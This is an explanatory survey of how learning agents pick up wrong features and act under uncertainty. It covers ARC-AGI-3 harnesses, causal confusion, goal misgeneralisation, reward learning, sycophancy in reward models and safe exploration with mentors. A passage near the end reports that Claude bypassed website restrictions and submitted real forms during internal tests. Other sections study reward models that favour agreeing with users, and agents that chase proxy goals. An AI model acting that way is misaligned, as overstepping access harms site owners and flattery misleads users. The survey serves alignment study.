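When Astra could also run code, it built its own tools. In a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, added others for combat and for guards on patrol, and used another to check its predictions against what happened.

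### Deciding what the objects are, then writing their rules

Zeng and colleagues' system, also called Schema, makes this way of working explicit. It is a harness that requires a language model to write its understanding of a game as a program. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, they compare the model's task to that of a physicist, who must decide what a law is about before writing it down. They divide the work into two problems:

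- State grounding turns the raw picture into objects, properties and relations that the program can track.
- Mechanism discovery finds how these change under each action, and expresses the changes as rules.

In the sorting room, state grounding would turn a patch of brown pixels into "crate within reach". Mechanism discovery would add a rule that command 2 closes the gripper. The program then predicts the next observation from its current internal state, the latest observation and an action.

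The agent works in a loop. After writing or changing the program, it replays every recorded action and compares the predictions with what happened. It then searches inside the program, without using any moves in the game, for a sequence of actions that reaches a chosen goal. The goal can be winning or reaching a situation that would test an uncertain rule. The harness then carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as a prediction is wrong.

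On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in its usual coding software. With Schema, it scored 99.2% and completed all 183 levels, using 57% as many actions as the human baseline. The public games are easier than the private ones, and ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on them as a measure of progress. But Fable 5's training data ended in January 2026, before the full set came out, so it is unlikely to have memorised most of the answers.

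To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that had taken people the most actions:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| full system | 72.9% |
| notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| no replay of past actions | 62.3% |
| no search inside the program | 59.2% |
| no stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

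One run shows why stopping after a wrong prediction matters so much. The agent had learned that yellow stations refilled its energy, and assumed it could use each one repeatedly. When it first moved off a station, it saw bare floor where the program had predicted the station would still be. Without the check, the agent carried out the other 42 actions of its plan, returned to the empty spot and ran out of energy.

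Replaying past moves guards against a different mistake. In the mirror game, an agent that didn't do this changed a rule to explain the current level. The new rule contradicted its earlier observations, and the share of recorded moves that its program predicted correctly fell from 97.7% to 65.2%.

### Finding a feature that nobody listed

One of the DiG-bench games resembles the blicket task, except that the relevant feature isn't an object at all. The player types strings of the letters a to d, and the game answers yes or no according to a hidden rule. Zeng and colleagues followed GPT-6 Astra through one level with Schema:

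| Astra's rule at the time | Strings it tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | a | yes |
| ends in a | b, c, d, ab, ba | no to all, so "ba" refutes the rule |
| starts and ends in a | aa, aba, ac | yes to all, so "ac" refutes the rule |
| has more a's than b's | baa, abba, cad | yes, no, yes, as predicted |

Astra then classified eight new strings correctly. It had started by looking at positions and ended with the difference between two counts, a variable that does not appear in the input. The last three strings were well chosen because they changed the order of the letters while testing the count. Over three runs at its medium reasoning setting, Astra won an average of 19.3 of the 21 public games with Schema and 8.7 without it. At the maximum setting the difference was much smaller, 20.3 against 18.0, so a model that reasons for longer can apparently do much of this work without being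 made to write a program.

### What the games leave out

Every ARC-AGI-3 game is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and nothing moves until the player acts. A single trial can therefore show what an action does in a given state. A single trial was less informative for Niv's players, who could lose after choosing the right picture or win after choosing the wrong one.

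Schema's check would have trouble in the sorting room because the radio plays at random. No program could reproduce the robot's whole history, and one that tried to predict the radio would be wrong about half the time, so the harness would interrupt plans after two actions on average. Someone would have to tell the harness to ignore the radio, or the agent would have to discover that the radio doesn't matter, which is the problem it was supposed to solve. The hatch is harder still, because it also changes by chance but the robot can't ignore it. Zeng and colleagues cite other systems that write probabilistic programs, which would suit such a room better.

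A player in these games starts without knowing the goal, but finishing a level confirms that it has reached one. It can safely ignore anything that has no effect on finishing levels, just as an agent could ignore the animal in the crate if only deliveries counted. Researchers use moral cases to study the separate question of whether models notice features that matter morally.

ARC Prize says the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it plans a successor for early 2027 that will test whether AI systems can come up with new ideas. MazeBench, a larger game with 256 connected rooms and 100 gems to collect, already gives people more room to outperform AI agents. Astra with Schema learned how sliding on ice works after about 2,600 actions, and used the rule to solve a new ice maze almost 25,000 actions later. In 36 hours it collected 33 gems, slightly more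 than the median of 29 among the fifty leading human players. The top eight people collected between 77 and 80, though they took at least twice as many actions as Astra, and most took far more.

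## Why do agents learn the wrong features, and how can people correct them?

While the sorting robot trains, the lamp is lit exactly when a crate is within reach. The rules "grip when a crate is within reach" and "grip when the lamp is lit" therefore produce the same commands and earn the same reward. The robot cannot learn which rule is right from more deliveries under these conditions, however many it makes. The lamp is a proxy feature, which means that it matches what matters during training but is not itself what matters.

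The two rules lead to different actions when the lamp fails. If the bulb burns out, a robot that follows the lamp fetches a crate, sees no light and keeps pressing command 1. If the lamp sticks on, the robot closes its gripper on nothing and then keeps pressing command 4. Nothing in training favoured the crate over the lamp, so the result depends on which one the learning method picks up more easily. A lamp that always looks the same may well be easier to recognise than crates of different shapes.

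### Copying the operator

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce an expert's actions from recordings. Causal confusion occurs when the policy ties those actions to features that accompany them but don't cause them. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded driver's actions well, because a driver who starts braking continues for many frames. When the network drives, however, the light stays off, because only the network's own braking would turn it on. With the dashboard masked, the network has to rely on what is in the road, such as a pedestrian, and it drives well.

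De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five standard tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the observations. In three Atari games, for instance, it appeared as a symbol on the screen. The imitators that saw it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the imitator with the extra information predicted the expert's moves in new recordings better than the one without it, but played worse. Another group's results on simulated driving show the same pattern:

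| | With the car's past path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the driver (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

A similar problem can arise in the sorting room. Suppose an operator grips a crate, presses command 2 for 20 steps during a jam, and then presses command 4. A robot that repeats the previous command matches the operator on 20 of the 21 steps after the grip, but misses the one that delivers the crate.

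To find the right features, de Haan and colleagues treat every subset of them as a possible explanation of the expert's behaviour, so six features give 64 possible explanations. They train one network to learn a policy for each subset by hiding a random selection of features each time and giving it an input that marks the visible ones. They then run the network with different features hidden and use the total reward of each run to estimate how much each feature helps or hurts. In the two tasks without images, this method found the correct features within tens of runs. A rival method needed about 1,500 runs to do as well on one of those tasks.

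In another version, the expert says what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most. This took far fewer answers from the expert than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert keeps saying what to do in situations the imitator has reached, but it didn't work on the Atari games. Both versions need features that are already separate. When the researchers scrambled the features of one task together, the results got worse.

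Trying out policies works for the brake light because a car that waits for the light soon gets into trouble. It would not work for the lamp, because in the original room the policy that follows the lamp gets exactly as much reward as the one that follows the crate. Someone has to change the room. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the state in which each run starts. In the sorting room, a technician could unscrew the bulb before some of the demonstrations. The operator would still grip the crates, which would show that the lamp doesn't matter. The method works without rewards or questions to the expert. Under certain assumptions, it never discards a feature that influences the expert. The researchers tested it only on two simple control systems.

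A proxy is easier to remove once someone has identified it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the proxy is the previous action, which lets its method learn from recordings alone, but the method does not address other proxies. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026) lists several in current robots. Some general-purpose policies tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction, and models that combine vision, language and action often respond little to changes in wording. Each case has needed either its own fix or the more demanding approach of questioning an expert during training, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

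### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong feature when its reward is correct. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent stays competent under new conditions but pursues something other than the reward it trained on. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

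A success rate can hide the fact that an agent has learned the wrong feature. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. Agents often run into the coin on their way to the end, and the paper suggests that the small difference may come from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

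"Run to the end" only approximately describes what the agent had learned. The agent had two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave high values to positions next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases, leaving the position that the critic rated highest. So the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value being at the wall, but neither had learned the goal of getting the coin.

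More varied training can fix this if the right feature varies. The 100,000 levels differed in layout but not in where the coin was. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins in the other four-fifths too. The problem was harder to fix in mazes, where an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept using the location as a proxy until the cheese's positions covered quite a large region.

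Suppose the bulb is dead in 2% of the sorting robot's training runs. A robot that follows the lamp then earns at most 98% of the possible reward, so it can earn slightly more by following the crate. Results from CoinRun suggest that even this small difference can greatly help the robot learn the right feature. Unscrewing the bulb is easy, but an engineer who has never suspected the lamp will vary the crates and the floor and leave the lamp as it is.

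Sometimes the training doesn't show which goal the designer intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. That is a mistake only if the designer cared about shape rather than colour, and the training reward didn't distinguish between them. *CoinRun* describes a method that keeps learning in the new levels without reward information, and its agent turned back for the coin. But such a method needs access to the new conditions, which an engineer may not have before something goes wrong.

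### Learning the reward from comparisons

If a designer can't write down a reward, the agent can learn one from people's choices. A person watches two pieces of behaviour, A and B, and picks the better one. The usual model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, assumes that:

P(the person picks B) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r is the total reward of each piece. If B is worth 1 more than A, the person picks B 73% of the time. Training fits the reward function to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, and a policy then learns to maximise it.

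Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on three simulated robot tasks. They knew the true reward and generated 52,326 comparisons from it for each task:

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
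| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the examples showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore tended to increase as the spoon moved further back, instead of as it got closer to the mouth. A spoon 5 cm behind the mouth is as bad as one 5 cm in front, but it got a higher learned reward than a spoon at the mouth. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast, because speed was slightly correlated with reward in the examples. This policy got a learned reward of 45, while the policy that reached the target got only 3.4.

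The problem didn't show up in the accuracy figures because the test comparisons came from the same sort of behaviour as the training comparisons. Maximising the learned reward led the robot into situations that neither set contained. When Tien and colleagues added a penalty for straying from familiar behaviour, the results got even worse. Removing irrelevant features such as joint speeds helped a lot in the reaching task but didn't help in the feeding task, where the robot was misusing a feature that did matter.

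A robot may need a feature to learn what acting well is, even if it doesn't need that feature to act well. In one experiment, a feeding robot succeeded 97% of the time with full information. When the researchers hid the food, a robot with a learned reward succeeded only 4% of the time, because it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time with the food hidden.

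Greater skill can make a wrong reward more harmful. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study agents that maximise a fixed proxy for the designer's preferences over outcomes. Under their conditions, a capable enough agent does worse than an untrained one unless the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits of information (a yes-or-no answer supplies at most one). They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives good outcomes, though a designer would have to know that amount.

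### Two rewards that fit the same behaviour

Even unlimited data can leave several reward functions standing. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which ones remain for each kind of data. Often the ambiguity does no harm. Take these two rewards for the sorting robot, with the discount factor at 0.9:

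| What the robot does | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| grips a crate | 0 | 0.45 |
| holds it for another step | 0 | −0.05 |
| delivers it | 1 | 0.5 |
| lets it go or drops it | 0 | −0.5 |

If the robot grips a crate and delivers it on the next step, the first reward gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the second gives 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. If it waits a step in between, both give 0.81. The best policy is the same under both rewards, in this room and any other. Researchers can produce such pairs by choosing a number Φ for each state and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, which is called potential shaping. In the example, Φ is 0.5 while the robot holds a crate and 0 otherwise.

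Other pairs of rewards are dangerous. Suppose the hatch jams at random on half of all pushes, and neither the operator nor the robot can tell when. One reward gives 1 if the crate goes through and 0 if it lands on the floor, and the other reverses these values. Both give 0.3 if the robot sets the crate aside instead.

| How often the hatch jams | Push, if deliveries pay | Push, if dropped crates pay | Set aside |
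|---|---|---|---|
| half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| one time in ten | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the first room, an operator who wanted crates on the floor would press the same buttons as one who wanted them delivered, so a robot that learned from the operator's actions could learn either reward. The mistake shows only when someone repairs the hatch, because the robot with the wrong reward then starts to set the crates aside. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for data that can't distinguish between rewards with the same average in the training room. The learned reward can then give any value to an action whose results have different probabilities in a new room.

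The robot could learn which reward is right by watching the operator in both rooms, or by asking someone to compare a delivered crate with a dropped one. In theory, unlimited comparisons of short pieces of behaviour determine the reward of everything that can happen. This works only if people sometimes pick the worse piece, and do so as often as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Under that formula, if someone picks the better of two pieces 73% of the time, its reward is 1 higher than the other's. If they always picked it, the robot would learn which piece is better but not by how much. Real people's mistakes are unlikely to fit the formula exactly, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge.

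Comparisons can't determine the reward for situations that never occur. For example, a reward for gripping under a lit lamp and a reward for gripping a crate differ only when the lamp is lit with no crate there, or when a crate is under an unlit lamp. If neither ever happens, every demonstration and comparison fits both rewards.

### Longer answers and more agreeable ones

Developers of language models often train a reward model on comparisons that people or other models make between answers. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. One proxy for quality is length, since better answers are often longer. Another is agreement with the user, which researchers call sycophancy when it is excessive. *Reward Bias Substitution*, discussed below, lists others in current reward models, including confidence, the position of an answer and redundant white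 space. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds exclamation marks and bold text.

Newer reward models still favour answers that agree with the user, though less than an older one does. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where each model scored the right answer highest when the user suggested no answer. When the user did suggest one, all five showed significant sycophancy, but the four newer models did much better than the old one.

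Part of the cause is in the comparisons people make between answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites evidence that people are more likely to choose answers that match a user's views. The reward model learns this tendency from their choices, and training amplifies it. Suppose a language model agrees with a mistaken user half the time, and the reward model adds a tiny bonus for agreement to otherwise equal scores. If the system writes eight answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, that answer agrees with the user unless all eight disagree, so it agrees 255 times out of 256. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested for such a bonus by scoring 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. On some prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average, and such prompts appeared in several benchmarks and with several types of reward model.

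Written principles don't necessarily prevent agents from learning the wrong features. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had the language model Gemma compare answers using the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Because this reward model scores answers on a list of named features, the researchers could see that weight and penalise sycophancy, and users' stated opinions then had less influence. This method makes a bias easy to correct only if the list includes it.

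Correcting an agent's reliance on one proxy can also make it rely on another. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a penalty on length is most likely to teach the agent to favour agreement and expressed confidence, because those features also carry some information about quality. A uniform penalty can also remove useful content.

### Pairs that differ in what matters

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to avoid having to list the proxies. Their method, CROME, lists what should matter instead, and creates extra training pairs:

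1. A large language model names the features that make an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy.
2. It rewrites an answer so that one of these features gets better or worse. The reward model learns to score the better version higher.
3. The method attaches the same two answers to an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the reward model learns to score them equally.
4. It keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

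Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg, and the improved answer adds the time for a soft yolk. The improved answer is also longer, so step 2 alone might teach the reward model to favour length. Step 3 puts the same two answers under a question about the capital of Peru. The longer answer is no better there, so a reward model that favours length gets a larger penalty. The penalty is smallest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 0.81 when they differ by 1.

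On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better answer, the results for one base model were:

| | Ordinary training | RRM, an earlier remedy | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Hard chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

The gains are large for safety and reasoning but not consistent elsewhere. With a different type of reward model, CROME scored 65.8% on hard chat, below RRM's 69.2%. Srivastava and colleagues also tested rewordings that keep the meaning, and CROME did better than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds. But it was still nearly as sensitive to rewording overall, since its accuracy fell by 19.8% from the original test to the reworded one, compared with 21.5% for RRM.

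According to the theorem, the number of proxies hardly affects how much data the method needs. The theorem assumes that changing a good feature never changes a proxy. The egg example violates this assumption, and step 3 is a practical patch for the problem. The method also requires many calls to a language model and relies on that model to identify what matters. It still produced gains with a weaker model, but if the model leaves out a feature that people care about, step 2 never creates pairs that teach that feature. A model that favors agreement, as Gemma apparently did, could also pass on that bias.

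### Teaching the robot a feature it lacks

Sometimes the agent has no feature that would explain what a person is correcting. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, describe a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee over a laptop. A person pushes the arm away, but the robot's reward covers only things like height above the table. If it had to explain the push with those features, it might conclude that the person cares about the table. Their method works as follows:

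1. The robot estimates how well its known features could explain the push. If the fit is too poor, it concludes that a feature is missing.
2. It asks for "feature traces". The person moves the arm to where the feature is strongest, directly above the laptop, and then away until it no longer matters. They do this several times, in different directions.
3. A neural network learns a number between 0 and 1 for every position. The number should fall along each trace, and all traces should start at about the same value and end at about the same value.
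4. The robot adds the new feature to its reward with a weight of zero. It then goes back to the original push and adjusts the weight by comparing the path it had planned with the one the person pushed it towards.
5. It plans a new path.

Each trace provides a lot of data because every pair of positions on it is a comparison. At the experiments' average of 39 positions per trace, ten traces give 7,410 pairs. Matching the traces' starts and ends adds another 90 pairs.

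Bobu and colleagues tried this with a real robot arm and six features. From ten traces, the network learned most of the features well, including the distance to the laptop. It learned only the general shape of the hardest one, a penalty for passing between two objects. In three tasks with one missing feature each, the learned rewards were closer to the true ones than those of a method that learned everything from full demonstrations. This held for every amount of data they tried, even though the demonstrations contained more positions. From a demonstration, the network has to learn both what matters and how much it matters, while from a trace it learns only what matters. Tien and colleagues' results with an itch-scratching robot support teaching features separately. More data and a bigger network didn't improve the robot's performance, but it rose sharply once the researchers provided a ready-made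 feature for "has scratched".

Twelve people who had never used the method then taught three features in a simulator. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones, and rewards built on them still beat those from the method based on demonstrations. But all twelve had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. An expert also supplied the corrections that set the weights.

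The method also has trouble with proxies. The robot's sensors gave it 27 numbers, some for positions and some for the hand's orientation, and the two kinds changed together so often in the traces that the researchers had to train on one kind at a time. They also expect difficulty with abstract features, such as comfort, and with features that change abruptly. Whether a crate has an animal in it is an abrupt feature, because it can't change gradually along a path. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that haven't started work. A person teaches each feature separately and then shows how to combine them, so the person has to think of the features before anything goes wrong.

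### When the teacher is still learning

All of these methods assume that the person being copied or questioned knows what they are doing. A new operator in the sorting room may not know what the commands do either. Their early presses are experiments, and a robot that mistakes them for an expert's choices will learn the wrong reward. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from seeing such a person's actions but not the rewards they receive.

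The observer can find the best action by guessing that it is the operator's latest choice. This works as long as the operator's average loss per step, compared with the best choice, shrinks towards zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who follows this rule loses at most 1 more in total than the operator loses while learning.

A robot that watches an operator can't count on learning the operator's full reward. Suppose the operator can fetch crates from three stacks and always uses the left one. This fits both a reward of 1 for the left stack and 0 for the others, and a reward of one third for each. When the left stack runs out, the robot can't tell whether the other two are just as good or worthless. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method of inference can avoid this problem.

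People who keep choosing worse options some of the time reveal more about the options' rewards. In the second model, the operator picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(βR̂), where R̂ is their current estimate of its reward and β measures how consistently they choose. The estimates approach the true rewards over time. The observer infers the differences in reward from how often the operator chooses each option. If β is 1 and an experienced operator uses the left stack 60% of the time and the right one 10%, the left stack's reward is higher by log 6, or about 1.79.

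Early experiments distort the count less as the operator makes more choices. If the operator spread the first 100 choices evenly over the three stacks and then chose the left one 60% of the time, the middle one 30% and the right one 10%, the observer would estimate the difference between left and right at 1.54 after 1,000 choices and 1.76 after 10,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks in this way, both for single choices and for tasks with many states. The guarantee is weak for options that the operator rarely picks. The observer also has to know β, because if it assumed that β was 2, it would halve every difference.

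They offer no experiments, and they note that real people don't fit the second model exactly. They also leave open how much more an observer could learn by acting through the person as well as watching. For example, a robot that blocked the left stack for a day would see which other stack the operator turned to.

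## How should an agent act before it knows what its actions do?

An agent that learns by trial has to act before it knows the consequences. This does little harm in the original sorting room, where the worst result of a press is a crate on the floor. Some of the proofs, such as Lamb and colleagues', assume that the agent can't break anything permanently. But some real actions are irreversible, and a single one can limit what the agent achieves afterwards.

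### Two unknown commands

Suppose the robot discovers that it also has commands 5 and 6. One of them repairs the hatch permanently and the other burns out the robot's motor, but the robot doesn't know which is which. Over the rest of its working life, it can expect to deliver this many crates:

| What the robot does | If 5 repairs and 6 burns out | If 6 repairs and 5 burns out |
|---|---|---|
| leaves both alone | 100 | 100 |
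| presses 5 | 200 | 0 |
| presses 6 | 0 | 200 |

The two worlds look identical until the robot presses one of the new commands, so it can't learn which world it is in by watching for longer. If it presses neither, it never learns which one would have doubled its deliveries, but if it presses either, it may never deliver anything again. Whatever strategy it uses, including tossing a coin or waiting before it presses, its expected deliveries in the two worlds add up to at most 200. In at least one world, it can therefore expect no more than 100 deliveries when 200 were possible. If its working life were ten times as long, the loss would be ten times as large.

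*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes this argument with a world in which one action earns a reward of 1 at every step and another leads to what Kosoy calls a trap, a state where the agent earns nothing forever. In a second world, what the two actions do is swapped, and no algorithm can do well in both worlds. Learning methods that never stop exploring at random eventually enter every trap they come across. If the robot picks one of its six commands at random on 1% of its steps, it has an 81% chance of burning out its motor within 1,000 steps.

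Most theoretical guarantees avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or is regularly reset. Others compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its present state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) points out that an agent then counts as successful even after it has ruined everything. For example, a robot with a burnt-out motor is not penalized for the damage, because every command now earns the same reward.

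Trying actions blindly is more dangerous when traps are easier to reach. Under the conditions that Marklund and colleagues study, random behaviour is safe, and agents become dangerous as they become competent. An untrained humanoid robot falls over, and a coding agent that acted at random would struggle to get any change accepted into the software that runs a power grid. If burning out its motor took one exact sequence of ten commands, a robot choosing at random among six commands would have about one chance in 60 million of doing so in ten tries. If a single command were enough, the chance would be one in six on the first try.

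### Removing the dangerous actions

A designer who knows which actions are dangerous can make them unavailable. Anthropic took a similar step in October 2026 when it cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company's model Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. Ignorance may not have been the cause, since a language model can predict in general terms what a submit button does. The restriction prevents real submissions either way, because a form on a practice website never reaches a real office. However, practice websites may not reveal everything a model would do on real ones.

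This approach requires someone who can list the dangerous actions beforehand, but people can often avoid a danger without being able to write down a rule for it. Kosoy argues that for any task a person can do, the necessary knowledge already exists, and the difficulty is getting it into the machine.

### Handing decisions to an adviser

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can let an adviser choose the next action, and then observes both the choice and what follows. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each one describes how the world works and how the adviser behaves in it. The agent then proceeds as follows:

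1. It picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it considers each one, and for a while follows the best policy under that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis still in play implies that the adviser would never take that action. If so, it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs after every step and discards hypotheses that have become very improbable.

Suppose the robot picks the hypothesis that command 5 repairs the hatch. Under the other hypothesis, command 5 is fatal and the adviser would never press it, so the robot delegates. If the adviser presses 5, the robot can rule out the other hypothesis without taking the risk itself. If the adviser delivers a crate instead, the robot learns nothing about command 5 and delegates again the next time it plans to press 5. If the adviser makes the repair on one turn in ten, the robot would need ten delegations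 on average to rule out the other hypothesis.

The guarantee requires an adviser who never enters a trap and who has at least some minimum chance of taking the best action in every state. Otherwise the adviser can be poor. If every action is safe, an adviser who acts at random is good enough, and the agent would end up performing much better than the adviser. Kosoy proves that the agent's average loss shrinks towards zero as its planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), gets longer. If the horizon grows by a factor of 10,000, the bound on the average loss falls to a tenth of its value, while the number of delegations grows only about tenfold.

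However, the proof assumes that the true world is on the list of hypotheses and that there are finitely many states and actions. The bound grows roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. Six yes-or-no features allow very many possible transition functions, so the bound would be useful only if the robot had already ruled most of them out.

### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of world models, in which the future can depend on the agent's whole history. Their agent ranks the models by probability and takes them from the top until they cover more than a fraction β of its belief. It then chooses the policy whose worst result among these models is best:

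π = argmax over policies of [ min over the chosen models ν of V(π, ν) ]

V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward from policy π if model ν is true. Suppose the robot gives 60% to the world in which command 5 repairs the hatch and 40% to the other. With β at 0.5, the first world is enough on its own, so the robot considers only that world, presses 5 and has a 40% chance of destroying itself. With β at 0.95, it must consider both worlds. The worst result across them is 0 deliveries if it presses either command and 100 if it presses neither, so it presses neither.

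A robot this pessimistic would never find out about the repair, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to calculate the value the mentor would achieve. It hands the decision to the mentor if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random amount, or if its own worst-case value is zero. In the example, 200 deliveries count as a value of 1, and the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If the draw suggests that the mentor would make the repair, the mentor's value is 1 and the robot's worst-case value is 0.5, so the robot hands over the decision with a probability of 25%.

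Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of handing over falls to zero. They also prove a safety result about events that have never happened before. For an event E, the probability that the agent is the first to cause it is at most:

(1 − β) / w(E)

Here w(E) is the probability that the agent initially gives to a false model. In this model, the world behaves like the true one until E happens, and then all reward stops forever. As long as E hasn't happened, every observation fits the false model exactly as well as the true one, so experience can't rule it out. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps treating E as worthless, even if nobody has told it what E is or that E is bad.

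The protection depends heavily on w(E), though. If w(E) is one in a thousand, a β of 0.99999 keeps the probability below 1%. If it is one in a million, the same β guarantees nothing. Some such limit is unavoidable, because every moment is new in some respect, such as the exact number of songs the radio has played, and an agent that treated every novelty as a possible disaster could do nothing by itself. In effect, the initial probabilities determine which new features the agent will be careful about. The protection also ends once the mentor has caused the event, so it would end if the mentor dropped a single crate with an animal in it.

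The agent is an idealisation. No computer could carry out its calculation except with very simple sets of models, and the result about matching the mentor puts no limit on how long the matching takes.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A more practical agent might act alone in familiar situations and ask for help in the rest. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when this is safe. In the paper's model, each choice has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent has to keep the product of these probabilities high. A small average risk isn't enough, because an agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

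Another impossibility result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Suppose the belt has 1,000 sections, and in each section one of two commands is slightly risky. The mentor's answer for one section reveals nothing about the next. A robot that asks for help in 100 sections has to guess in the other 900, and it will be wrong in about half of those. Each mistake is only slightly dangerous, but the risks add up over a long enough time.

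The agent can do better if the mentor's rule belongs to a known family of rules that is simple enough to learn, such as "push if the hatch is open wider than some width". Advice must also carry over between similar situations. If x is the present situation and x′ an earlier one, Plaut and colleagues require that:

| safety of the mentor's action for x − safety in x of the mentor's action for x′ | ≤ L × distance between x and x′

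L is a fixed number that the agent doesn't need to know. An ordinary learning algorithm suggests an action. The agent then finds the nearest situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that same action. If that situation is close enough, the agent follows the suggestion. Otherwise it asks the mentor for help. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the distance limit keeps the harm from each mistake small. Under further conditions on how situations arise, the total added risk of catastrophe and how often the agent asks for help both fall towards zero as its planned running time increases.

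An agent can avoid catastrophe without doing its job well. For example, a robot that never moves is usually safe. The 2025 paper therefore extends the result to Markov decision processes with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. The agent gets nearly as much reward as the mentor but, unlike Kosoy's agent, is not guaranteed to do better than the mentor.

The number of questions depends on how many features go into the distance. For n features and T steps, the bound on the share of steps with a question shrinks as T to the power of −1/(2n + 2). Leaving out the constant factors, a million steps give:

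| Features in the distance | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 6 | 37% |
| 29 | 79% |

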